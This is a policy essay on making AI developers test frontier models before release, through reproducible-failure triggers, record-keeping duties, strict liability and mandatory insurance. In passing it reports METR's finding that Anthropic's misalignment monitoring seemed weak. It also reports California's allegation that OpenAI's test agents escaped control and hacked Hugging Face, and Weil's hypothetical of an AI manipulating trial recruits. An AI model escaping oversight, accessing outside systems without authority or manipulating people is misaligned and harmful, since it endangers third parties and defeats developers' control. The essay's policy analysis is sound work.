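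Vague promises also leave room for dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had revised since its previous report. A court would have struggled to decide whether Anthropic had broken a promise.

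METR's reviews are the best evidence on how well an outsider can judge a developer's testing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

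Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Examples found only in the internal version affected their judgement by suggesting that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

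For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

These reviews suggest that skilled outsiders are more reliable at spotting weak evidence than at judging whether a model is dangerous. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should focus on producing and publishing more evidence. A trigger based on a specific, repeatable failure would therefore be much more reliable than one based on an overall verdict of "unsafe".

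### Missing test records

It is much easier to prove that records are missing than that a model has hidden faults. An inspector can ask for the test plan, the raw results and the reasons for releasing the model, and see within days whether they exist. The developer controls all of these records, and the inspector can check for them before anyone is harmed.

Kierans and colleagues argue for a broad duty to document. The DO-178C standard for aviation software already requires developers to keep traceable records throughout a program's life. In the United States, they argue, voluntary standards already have some legal force, because courts can find a company negligent for omitting a reasonable precaution even when its whole industry omits it. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. A voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology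 suggests that developers have a plan for halting an unacceptably dangerous system. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a company without such a plan would be liable for resulting damage, but this goes further than the tugboat case, and a claimant would still have to prove that the missing plan caused the harm.

Records can also make a hidden flaw easier to prove. A proposed EU directive would have given people harmed by high-risk AI access to a developer's documents, and let courts presume a breach of duty if the developer withheld them. The Commission dropped it in 2025. The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office access to documents but gives victims no similar right. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive contains a similar presumption for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

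The main objection is that such a duty only produces paperwork. A developer that keeps perfect records of poor tests pays nothing, so the charge for missing records does not by itself make a flaw more expensive. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where companies followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. They want documents that record real decisions and trade-offs.

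Records that look complete can also mislead. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research and found that the report's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

In the earlier three-step example, if a presumption against developers with missing records raised the success rate of the last step, proof, from 60% to 90%, E would rise from $8.6 million to $13 million. That is just above the threshold and would lead to about $0.4 million of extra testing. A documentation duty is therefore useful mainly to support another trigger. The charge for missing records should be at least as large as the charge those records might have proved, because otherwise a developer with bad results would be better off losing the records.

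### How to write a trigger

On this evidence, the most workable trigger is a specific failure that an outsider can repeat, supported by reporting and record-keeping duties. A drafter could write such a trigger in five steps.

1. **Define what is on trial.** Name the model version, the safeguards in place and the tools it may use. Include later patches, so that a developer can't escape a charge by renaming the product.

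2. **Set a severity scale.** Measure what the fault adds to the harm a person could already do with other available tools. The shares below are illustrative, and the full charge should reflect the harm that a critical fault would do.

| Level | What the finder must show | Share of full charge |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An unwanted answer with no realistic route to serious harm | 0% |
| Moderate | A repeatable fault that could seriously harm one user or organisation | 5% |
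| Serious | Substantial new help with a major crime, or unauthorised access to outside systems | 30% |
| Critical | A material increase in the risk of mass death or loss of control | 100% |

3. **Require an independent finder and a second team.** Anyone should be able to submit a fault, with legal protection for good-faith testing, but a team that neither the finder nor the developer pays should have to reproduce it. Suppose 20 releases in 1,000 have a serious flaw, and a test catches 80% of those and wrongly fails 5% of the rest. It will produce 16 correct findings and 49 wrong ones. A second test with the same error rates leaves about 13 correct and two or three wrong. This works only if the teams make unrelated errors, so the second should use different prompts and settings. It should also have access to the developer's logs.

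4. **Set time limits.** The developer could have 15 days to answer a submission and the second team 45 days to confirm it, which keeps the cost as prompt as a respin. Liability for new findings could end a year after release, unless the developer concealed the fault or destroyed records. A developer that reports its own fault should pay less. If outsiders find only one concealed fault in four, the charge for concealment must be more than four times the charge for a reported one.

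5. **Allow one quick appeal.** The developer pays the charge into a neutral account and then has 30 days to challenge the reproduction, the severity level or the claim that the fault was new. A small panel of technical experts and a judge sees the evidence in full, including trade secrets, and publishes its reasons. If the developer wins, it gets the money back with interest.

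## Strict liability for harm

Courts already make companies pay for much of the harm they cause, so liability needs fewer new rules and institutions than most artificial costs. How strongly it encourages an AI developer to test depends on what a victim has to prove. The harder that is to prove, the less likely the developer is to pay, and the lower its expected private cost (E).

### What a claimant must prove

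The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. The claimant must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. If a developer skips a safety test and its model then gives someone dangerous medical advice, the claimant must show that a careful developer would have run the test, and that the test would have exposed the fault and changed the release.

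Testing helps a developer under this rule by making harm less likely and by providing evidence of care if harm happens anyway. But once the developer has done enough to satisfy a court, it gains little from testing further. Test results can also count against the developer by proving that it knew of a danger.

In a negligence case, a court can directly examine how a company tested its product. In August 2025 the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The estate alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch it a day before a Google product. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed.

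In a product liability case, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Some US courts treat a design as defective if it is less safe than consumers would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which comes close to asking whether the designer was careless.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, requires the least proof from the victim, who has to show only that the activity caused the harm. Good testing is no defence, so a developer benefits from a test only if it prevents harm. The developer still has a reason to keep testing as long as another dollar spent on it saves more than a dollar of expected damages.

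In the shared example, suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, and victims who sue for negligence win 30% of the time. E is then $15 million, just above the $12.5 million at which extra testing starts to pay. If strict liability raised their win rate to 80%, E would be $40 million, the same as for the respin. Both win rates are made up, because courts have decided too few AI cases to measure them.

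| Rule | Expected private cost (E) | Extra testing (v*) | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, paid at once | $15m | $1.8m | 67% |
| Negligence, paid six years later | $8.5m | $0 | 80% |
| Strict liability, paid at once | $40m | $11.6m | 25% |
| Strict liability, paid six years later | $22.6m | $5.9m | 44% |

At a discount rate of 10%, a six-year wait for damages cuts the extra testing by about half under strict liability and eliminates it under negligence. Lawmakers could undo much of this effect by adding interest to the award from the date of the harm, at a rate close to the developer's borrowing rate.

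The table treats the odds of liability as fixed, which understates how much testing a negligence rule could produce. Suppose courts set a clear testing standard, excused every developer that met it, and made the rest pay 80% of the time. The cheapest option for a developer that ignored the standard would be to spend $11.6 million on testing and expect $10 million in damages, so it would spend up to $21.6 million to comply. Negligence could then produce more testing than strict liability. No court has set such a standard for AI, and even expert reviewers struggle to judge whether a developer's testing was adequate.

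### The Future of Life Institute's two bills

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill, a draft that any US state legislature could adopt. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, promoted it in July 2026. The bill is meant to make developers fix their models before release instead of after a major incident, according to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

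**Harm.** The bill applies when an AI model causes any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. Property damage also adds up over twelve months. A hundred separate deaths that courts traced to one company's chatbots in a year would meet the threshold. A developer whose model caused 99 deaths would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue under other laws. The bill sets no minimum loss for infrastructure disruption, so lawyers would probably argue most about the word "significant".

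The draft covers a developer only if it has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer must also develop, maintain or control a "frontier" model, meaning one that can handle at least two kinds of mental task and could cause harm on the scale above. The draft puts the operations figure in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. It would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

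The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so a victim wouldn't have to persuade a court that they are. It covers accidents during training as well as after release. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

If one frontier developer trains a model and another modifies it, a victim can collect the full damages from either. The developer that pays can then claim a share from the other, based on how much each contributed to the harm. This protects victims when one developer is bankrupt, but it also means that a careful developer might pay for harm caused by a careless one's inadequate testing. That weakens the link between a developer's decisions and what it pays. The bill exempts customers, cloud providers, universities and smaller companies that build on the model, unless a frontier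 developer controls them.

The developer of an open-weight model is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version. Since the developer can't recall the model, it gains more from testing before release than a developer with a hosted model does. The drafting needs work. The bill's general liability clause has no five-year limit or foreseeability condition, and a claimant could argue that it covers open-weight models too. The open-weight clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never properly defines.

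Developers could not use their terms of service to limit liability or force victims into arbitration. Any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer cover a frontier developer's liability would be void. Read literally, this would void the developer's insurance, because an insurer promises to cover its customer's liability. A legislature that wants developers to carry insurance would have to add an exception.

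Victims have six years to sue after they discover the injury or reasonably should have discovered it. The state's attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for critical infrastructure.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a companion bill that covers harm of any size. It establishes that a frontier model is a product and the developer is its manufacturer, but the victim still has to prove a defect.

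| | Catastrophic harm bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Only harm above the thresholds | Any harm that state product law recognises |
| What the victim proves | The model caused the harm | The model was defective and the defect caused the harm |
| Who may have to pay | Frontier developers | Developers, distributors and businesses using the model |
| Test for a frontier developer | 10^26 operations and a frontier model | Either one |
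| Effect of good testing | Less chance of harm | Less chance of harm and a better defence |
| Test records | No duty to keep them | Kept for six years; a court may hold gaps against the developer |

The product bill is more specific about testing. A court would consider whether the developer looked for dangerous abilities, gave independent testers enough time and access to try to break the safeguards, and tested again after important changes. It would also look for a record of any decision to release despite a known risk. Following normal industry practice would not be a complete defence. Developers would therefore have more reason to do testing they can show a court than under the catastrophic harm bill, which gives them a reason to do whatever testing prevents disasters.

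### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. It imposes liability for AI and other software regardless of fault, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, and lets people claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount.

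A victim must still prove a defect and its link to the harm, but a court may presume either one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Most member states, though not Finland, also allow a "development risks" defence, which lets developers avoid liability if they prove that scientific knowledge at the time of release was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This could leave a large gap in liability for AI, since researchers don't yet know how to find many faults. It could also discourage a developer from publishing a better test, because that would make the defence harder to use next time.

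Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This matters for hosted models because developers change them often. In about August 2026, Reed Smith counted three member states that had written the directive into national law, twelve with drafts and five with no known public progress.

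European politicians are also arguing about whether to replace the AI liability directive that the Commission dropped in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a split in the European Parliament. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes in the debate the question of who should pay when an AI agent causes harm during testing, before the developer puts it on sale. The product directive may not cover such cases because it applies only to products on the market or in service.

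In the United States, courts still disagree about whether software is a product. A federal trial court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a Character.AI chatbot was a product, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let people sue developers on product liability principles. California already bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy and lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Bills in Michigan and Florida would give similar rights to minors. None of these measures would create the broad strict liability in the institute's first bill. Congress could also block such state laws, and *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responded to proposals for a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

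### The dispute over fault

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite. He objects to negligence mainly because courts applying it ask narrow questions. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so large. Similarly, he expects a court to excuse a developer that ran the standard tests, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

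Weil thinks this is a serious gap because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe. A developer can follow every best practice and still release a dangerous model. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider whether best practice was good enough, and might delay the release until better methods existed.

Ramakrishnan disagrees that negligence is so limited. Courts can find that a company was careless to sell a product at all. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no AI case in which a developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour. Courts could therefore judge the decision to release a model, but they may not do so reliably. He accepts that they sometimes dismiss such claims, and few AI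 cases have reached a judgment.

He would also make negligence easier to prove by letting juries infer it from a clear malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a child to commit suicide. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. If such a rule raised the probability of liability in the shared example from 30% to 60%, the developer would spend $8.8 million on extra testing, about three quarters of what it would spend under strict liability.

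Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about causation. Weil argues that victims will struggle to show that a missing test would have prevented their injury, because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when a defendant was clearly careless and the accident that care should have prevented then happened. He suspects that judges applying strict liability might demand stronger proof of causation, or quietly consider fault anyway.

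The two also disagree about abilities that are both useful and dangerous. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attacks but can't collect payment from everyone whose systems become safer. Weil answers that developers and their customers will accept the cost if the benefits exceed the risks. That works for benefits that customers pay for, but it doesn't answer Ramakrishnan's concern about benefits to everyone else.

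A narrower rule could impose strict liability only for especially dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. A model that attacks a power grid by itself might, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated code would, or one that finds flaws in simple code.

Both negligence and strict liability can discourage a developer from looking for problems. In a 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, suggested replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks as one way to reduce this disincentive. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought this was a partial solution at best and possibly harmful. Under strict liability, evidence that a model caused harm costs its developer even more. An open-weight release leaves fewer usage logs than a hosted model, so a developer could escape some claims by choosing the riskier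 form of release. Under negligence, a court might treat that choice as careless.

Critics on the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, also argued that people had already seen the damage from dynamite when courts imposed strict liability for blasting, whereas experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. One critic wrote that even Weil thought frontier AI was very unlikely to meet the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil replied that this misrepresented him. He believes the risk is high enough to meet the definition even when developers take reasonable care, but concedes that this is controversial and that a court would have to extend existing doctrine considerably. A statute like the institute's bill would make that extension unnecessary.

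The critics also thought it unfair to make a developer pay when it had done everything reasonable. But if the developer doesn't pay, an equally blameless victim usually bears the loss. For smaller injuries, the cost of proving fault may exceed the damages, which leaves the developer immune in practice. The critics proposed keeping a fault standard but making the developer disprove fault, much like the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

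### When the developer cannot pay

A company that can't pay the full damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the damages it can't pay give it no reason to test. In the shared example, a developer with $2 billion to lose has an E of $16 million under strict liability, even if it pays damages immediately, and spends only $2.5 million on extra testing. With $1 billion to lose, it spends nothing on extra testing. Extra testing is worth its cost only if the developer has at least about $1.6 billion to lose, or $2.8 billion if it pays damages six years later.

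Ramakrishnan uses this problem to argue for negligence liability. He imagines a developer with $5 billion of assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes that reduce the risk by different amounts. The last two columns below add each programme's cost to the average loss.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
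|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, although society would be far better off with the comprehensive one. A negligence rule can improve on this if courts would not hold a developer with the advanced programme liable. The advanced programme then costs the developer $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one, so the developer chooses it and the risk of disaster halves.

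Ramakrishnan says negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme too, but his figures don't support this. That programme costs $200 million, so the developer would still save $140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. If courts can recognise good testing, negligence gives a limited company reason to spend more on it than strict liability does, but the company's assets still limit that incentive. Compulsory insurance could make more money available to pay claims.

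Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough people for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. A court would award the victims ordinary damages as compensation, plus punitive damages to reflect the much greater disaster that such a system might have caused.

Charging developers for near misses works only if near misses are common. If a developer can pay at most $5 billion each time and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the charges can cover a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of harm. With only ten near misses, they can cover no more than $50 billion. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that governments may need an approval system if near misses are rare.

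The courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer would usually not have to pay them. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. So after a near miss that did $10 million of damage, a court could rarely add more than about $90 million, however large the risk.

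The institute's catastrophic harm bill does little about this problem because its thresholds leave out most near misses and it applies to the disasters most likely to bankrupt the developer.

### Flaws that cause no harm

In the shared example, one flawed release in 100 hurts someone. Victims win 80% of those cases, so even under strict liability the developer pays for only one flawed release in 125. A company that made five flawed releases a year would pay about once in 25 years. The average cost matches that of a respin, but most managers would never have to make a payment, whereas a chip company pays for nearly every serious fault it finds in new silicon.

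Shavell's argument for charging before anyone is hurt applies here. A $200 million penalty for one in five flawed releases would give the same E of $40 million as $5 billion in damages for one in 125, and many more companies could afford the penalty.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closer to this approach because the state doesn't have to wait for a victim to claim damages. It sued on 16 November 2026, about four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed earlier signs of escape, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The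 state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers conduct endangering the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties, a court order that OpenAI change its practices, and the surrender of any profits from the allegedly risky conduct. Taking those profits would tie the cost to what a developer gains by moving too fast, which a fixed penalty can't do. OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

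The case also complicates any rule meant to increase testing, because the testing itself caused the harm. If developers had to pay for accidents during tests but rarely for flaws they failed to look for, some would cut back on dangerous tests instead of building safer environments for them.

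## Mandatory insurance

Under strict liability, the developer in the shared example pays for only one flawed release in 125, and perhaps years later. A duty to insure would replace that rare payment with a regular premium. The developer would have to buy liability cover before releasing a model, and the insurer would base the premium on the claims it expected to pay.

Insurance lets an AI developer pass on the cost of an accident, which a chip company can't do with the cost of a respin. Once an insurer has promised to pay for accidents, the developer has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Mandatory insurance therefore encourages testing only if courts would hold the developer liable and the premium falls when the developer tests more.

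### From required cover to refusal

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposed mandatory insurance for the United States in July. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims, but it would leave insurers to judge the models.

The effect of mandatory insurance depends heavily on the minimum coverage required. In the shared example, a policy that covers the whole $5 billion of possible harm accounts for the full expected private cost (E) of $40 million. A $500 million policy accounts for $4 million of it, and a $50 million policy for $400,000.

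The insurer would then inspect the developer, a step known as underwriting. Weil expects the insurer to look at the computing power behind the model, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer plans to release it. The insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator. Weil prefers review by an insurer to letting developers choose and pay private certifiers, because an insurer that approves a dangerous model stands to lose its own money.

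An insurer would base the premium on the claims it expects to pay. If the developer has done no extra testing, its release has an 80% chance of being flawed, and expected claims are $32 million. If testing has cut that chance to 25%, they are $10 million. The insurer would add something for its own costs, and more where it can't tell how risky the model is. Weil describes this extra charge for uncertainty as a tax on opacity, which a developer could reduce by making its model easier to evaluate.

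Because the premium is due at the start, a developer can't discount it as it would discount damages six years away. The insurer can invest the money in the meantime, and competition would push it to share the gain with its customers. If it earns 4% a year, the premium would reflect an E of about $31.6 million, still well above the $22.6 million that an uninsured developer would calculate by discounting at 10%.

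Most policies also have a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer must cover, so an insured developer still has something at stake. But the developer pays the deductible only after harm occurs, and the deductible can't exceed what the developer can afford. In the shared example, even a $500 million deductible accounts for only $4 million of E.

The insurer can attach conditions to the policy, such as outside tests of the safeguards or complete logs of what the model's agents do. It usually enforces them by threatening to reject claims, which would leave victims unpaid. Lawmakers could instead require the insurer to pay the victim and let it recover the money from the developer, as British law does for car insurance.

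Finally, the insurer can refuse cover, which works like a ban if the law forbids release without insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives an example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so Iran's exports fell sharply.

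Weil's policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, a switch to open weights, or abilities beyond those the insurer had assessed would trigger a fresh review, while ordinary updates would not. To copy the timing of a respin, the law would also have to forbid release until the insurer had finished that review, because otherwise a developer could release first and dispute the premium afterwards.

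### How closely the premium must follow testing

Suppose a share s of the premium responds to testing and the rest depends on something else, such as the developer's revenue. Only the first part gives the developer a reason to test, so the best amount to spend becomes:

v* = ln(s·k·E·p0) / k

With an E of $40 million and the same made-up numbers as before, the results are:

| How the premium responds | Extra testing (v*) | Remaining chance of a flaw | Premium after testing |
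|---|---|---|---|
| All of it follows testing | $11.6m | 25% | $10m |
| Half of it follows testing | $4.7m | 50% | $26m |
| None of it follows testing | $0 | 80% | $32m |

Below a share of about 31%, the first dollar of testing saves less than a dollar of premium, so the developer does no extra testing. A flat premium of $32 million might still lead the developer to cancel a release that would earn little, but it gives the developer no reason to make a release safer.

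A flat premium could even reduce testing. A developer with $5 billion available to pay damages would spend $11.6 million on extra testing if uninsured, but nothing if fully insured at a flat price. A developer with only $1 billion would spend nothing either way, so flat-rate insurance would help its victims without changing its behaviour. Compulsory cover is most useful when the developer couldn't pay the damages itself. It does the most harm when a rich developer buys cover from an insurer that can't tell good testing from bad.

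Cost-sharing offsets some of this. If half the premium depends on testing and the developer also pays a quarter of every loss, $25 million of E still influences its decisions. It would then spend $6.9 million on extra testing, which leaves a 40% chance of a flaw.

Insurance also can't create pressure where the law creates no liability. Under the negligence rule in the shared example, a premium that fully reflected testing would lead to only $1.8 million of extra testing, and one that half reflected it would lead to none. Stricter liability has its own cost, however. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that the usual case for strict liability ignores how much more expensive it would be to compensate people through insurance.

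### Whether insurers would check the testing

In a December 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout argues that insurers reduce harm in spite of moral hazard only if their customers already take too little care and the insurers are able and willing to correct this. Trout expects the greatest benefit for catastrophic accidents that hurt bystanders, which managers also tend to underestimate.

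Frontier AI fits the first requirement well. Developers race each other, cannot pay for the largest disasters, and do safety research that also benefits rivals who did not fund it. The second requirement is much harder to meet because the technology changes too fast for past losses to be a reliable guide, and insurers usually exclude catastrophes when they have the choice.

Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate with a high limit, covering only catastrophic risks at a few major developers. Ideally, the cover would come from a single specialist insurer that the developers own together as a mutual. A single insurer can insist on inspections without losing customers to a more lenient rival. The mandate would also bar a developer from relying on a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has little independence and its losses are the developer's own.

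Some evidence suggests that such mandates work. Trout cites a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower, in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. But in economic theory, requiring companies to hold more assets may work better than insurance when they mainly control how likely an accident is, while insurance may be better when they mainly control how bad it will be. Testing before release mostly affects the likelihood, which may favour asset requirements.

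The most discouraging evidence comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches, ransomware attacks and similar incidents. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand that market, hoping that insurers would reward companies for better security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, say insurers never did this. The market grew, but it did little to strengthen its customers' security.

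The main problem was inspection. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires instead of testing their systems. The questions covered things such as whether the customer used encryption or multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A company could truthfully answer yes to both even if it had set them up badly. Most insurers then based the price on the customer's revenue and industry, so better security didn't lower it. This is the flat premium in the table.

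Insurers also lacked good data. Many companies didn't report attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry and led to steep price rises. Some insurers may have avoided recording incidents in detail because people suing their customers could have obtained the records. Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to recur with AI, which is even harder to inspect, and conclude that only rules imposed in advance will substantially change how developers test.

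Their article's description of how insurers behaved gives good reason to think the incentive was weak. But the article doesn't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so it can't rule out some benefit. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) replies directly to Schwarcz and Wolff. Cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously, and have agreed on several controls that customers must have. Trout thinks AI insurers could start with better methods, since they can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor. The reply is weaker on pricing. Trout argues that even a crude premium discourages excessive activity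 because it rises with a company's size and the scale of its releases. Such a premium may slow a race, but it doesn't reward a developer for testing a given release more thoroughly.

Nuclear power is Trout's best evidence that insurers can price the risk of a disaster with few past losses to study. By the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per year of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. Insurers also inspect plants and rate their safety, and critical incidents have fallen more than tenfold. But government inspectors also inspected the plants, so it's hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurance.

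The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Trout accepts that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to pay lawyers than to prevent harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by the insurer stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. To address this, Trout proposes compulsory disclosure and liability without fault. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting of AI harms, but as part of regulation rather than as a way to make insurance work.

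### What developers can buy in 2026

A mandate also needs insurers willing to sell the insurance, and they are currently moving away from AI. A standard clause excluding generative AI from general business liability policies became available in the United States in January 2026. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. One insurer's version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an unproven allegation.

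A filing doesn't always lead to an exclusion. The insurer AIG, for example, obtained permission for one but said it had no plans to use it. Many older policies still cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think fears about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect specialist AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, into a US business now worth $16.5 billion. They may be right about the size of the market, but cyber insurers built that market without checking their customers' security very well.

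Some insurers already sell specialist AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires customers to pass an outside audit before it covers them. But CSIS found that specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. These policies mainly serve businesses that use AI or build on it, and a frontier developer would need far more cover.

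Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how much cover it has. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report in which sources disputed the figure, and the highest was $300 million. In the shared example, $300 million of cover accounts for just $2.4 million of E, far below the $12.5 million threshold for extra testing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

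In October 2026 Anthropic gave prospective investors a similar warning about future losses. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that, in the filing for its public share sale, the company said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to the company, even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, but insurers themselves say the same about this one.

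CSIS gives two main reasons for the shortage. A fault in a widely used model could hurt thousands of an insurer's customers at once, so the insurer can't count on only a few of them claiming at a time. Insurers also can't see how customers use AI or whether their controls work. To address this, CSIS wants licensed private verifiers and a national database of AI incidents. The verifier proposal calls for some caution because Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored the research. But EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) also supports better data, concluding that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price.

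If a legislature required $5 billion of cover today, developers probably couldn't buy it. Insurers would refuse careful and careless developers alike, so a refusal wouldn't show which models were well tested. The requirement would act as a general ban on releases, or developers would comply only formally, through captives (insurers they own themselves). CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives. A workable mandate would have to start at an amount insurers can pay, with larger losses funded another way.

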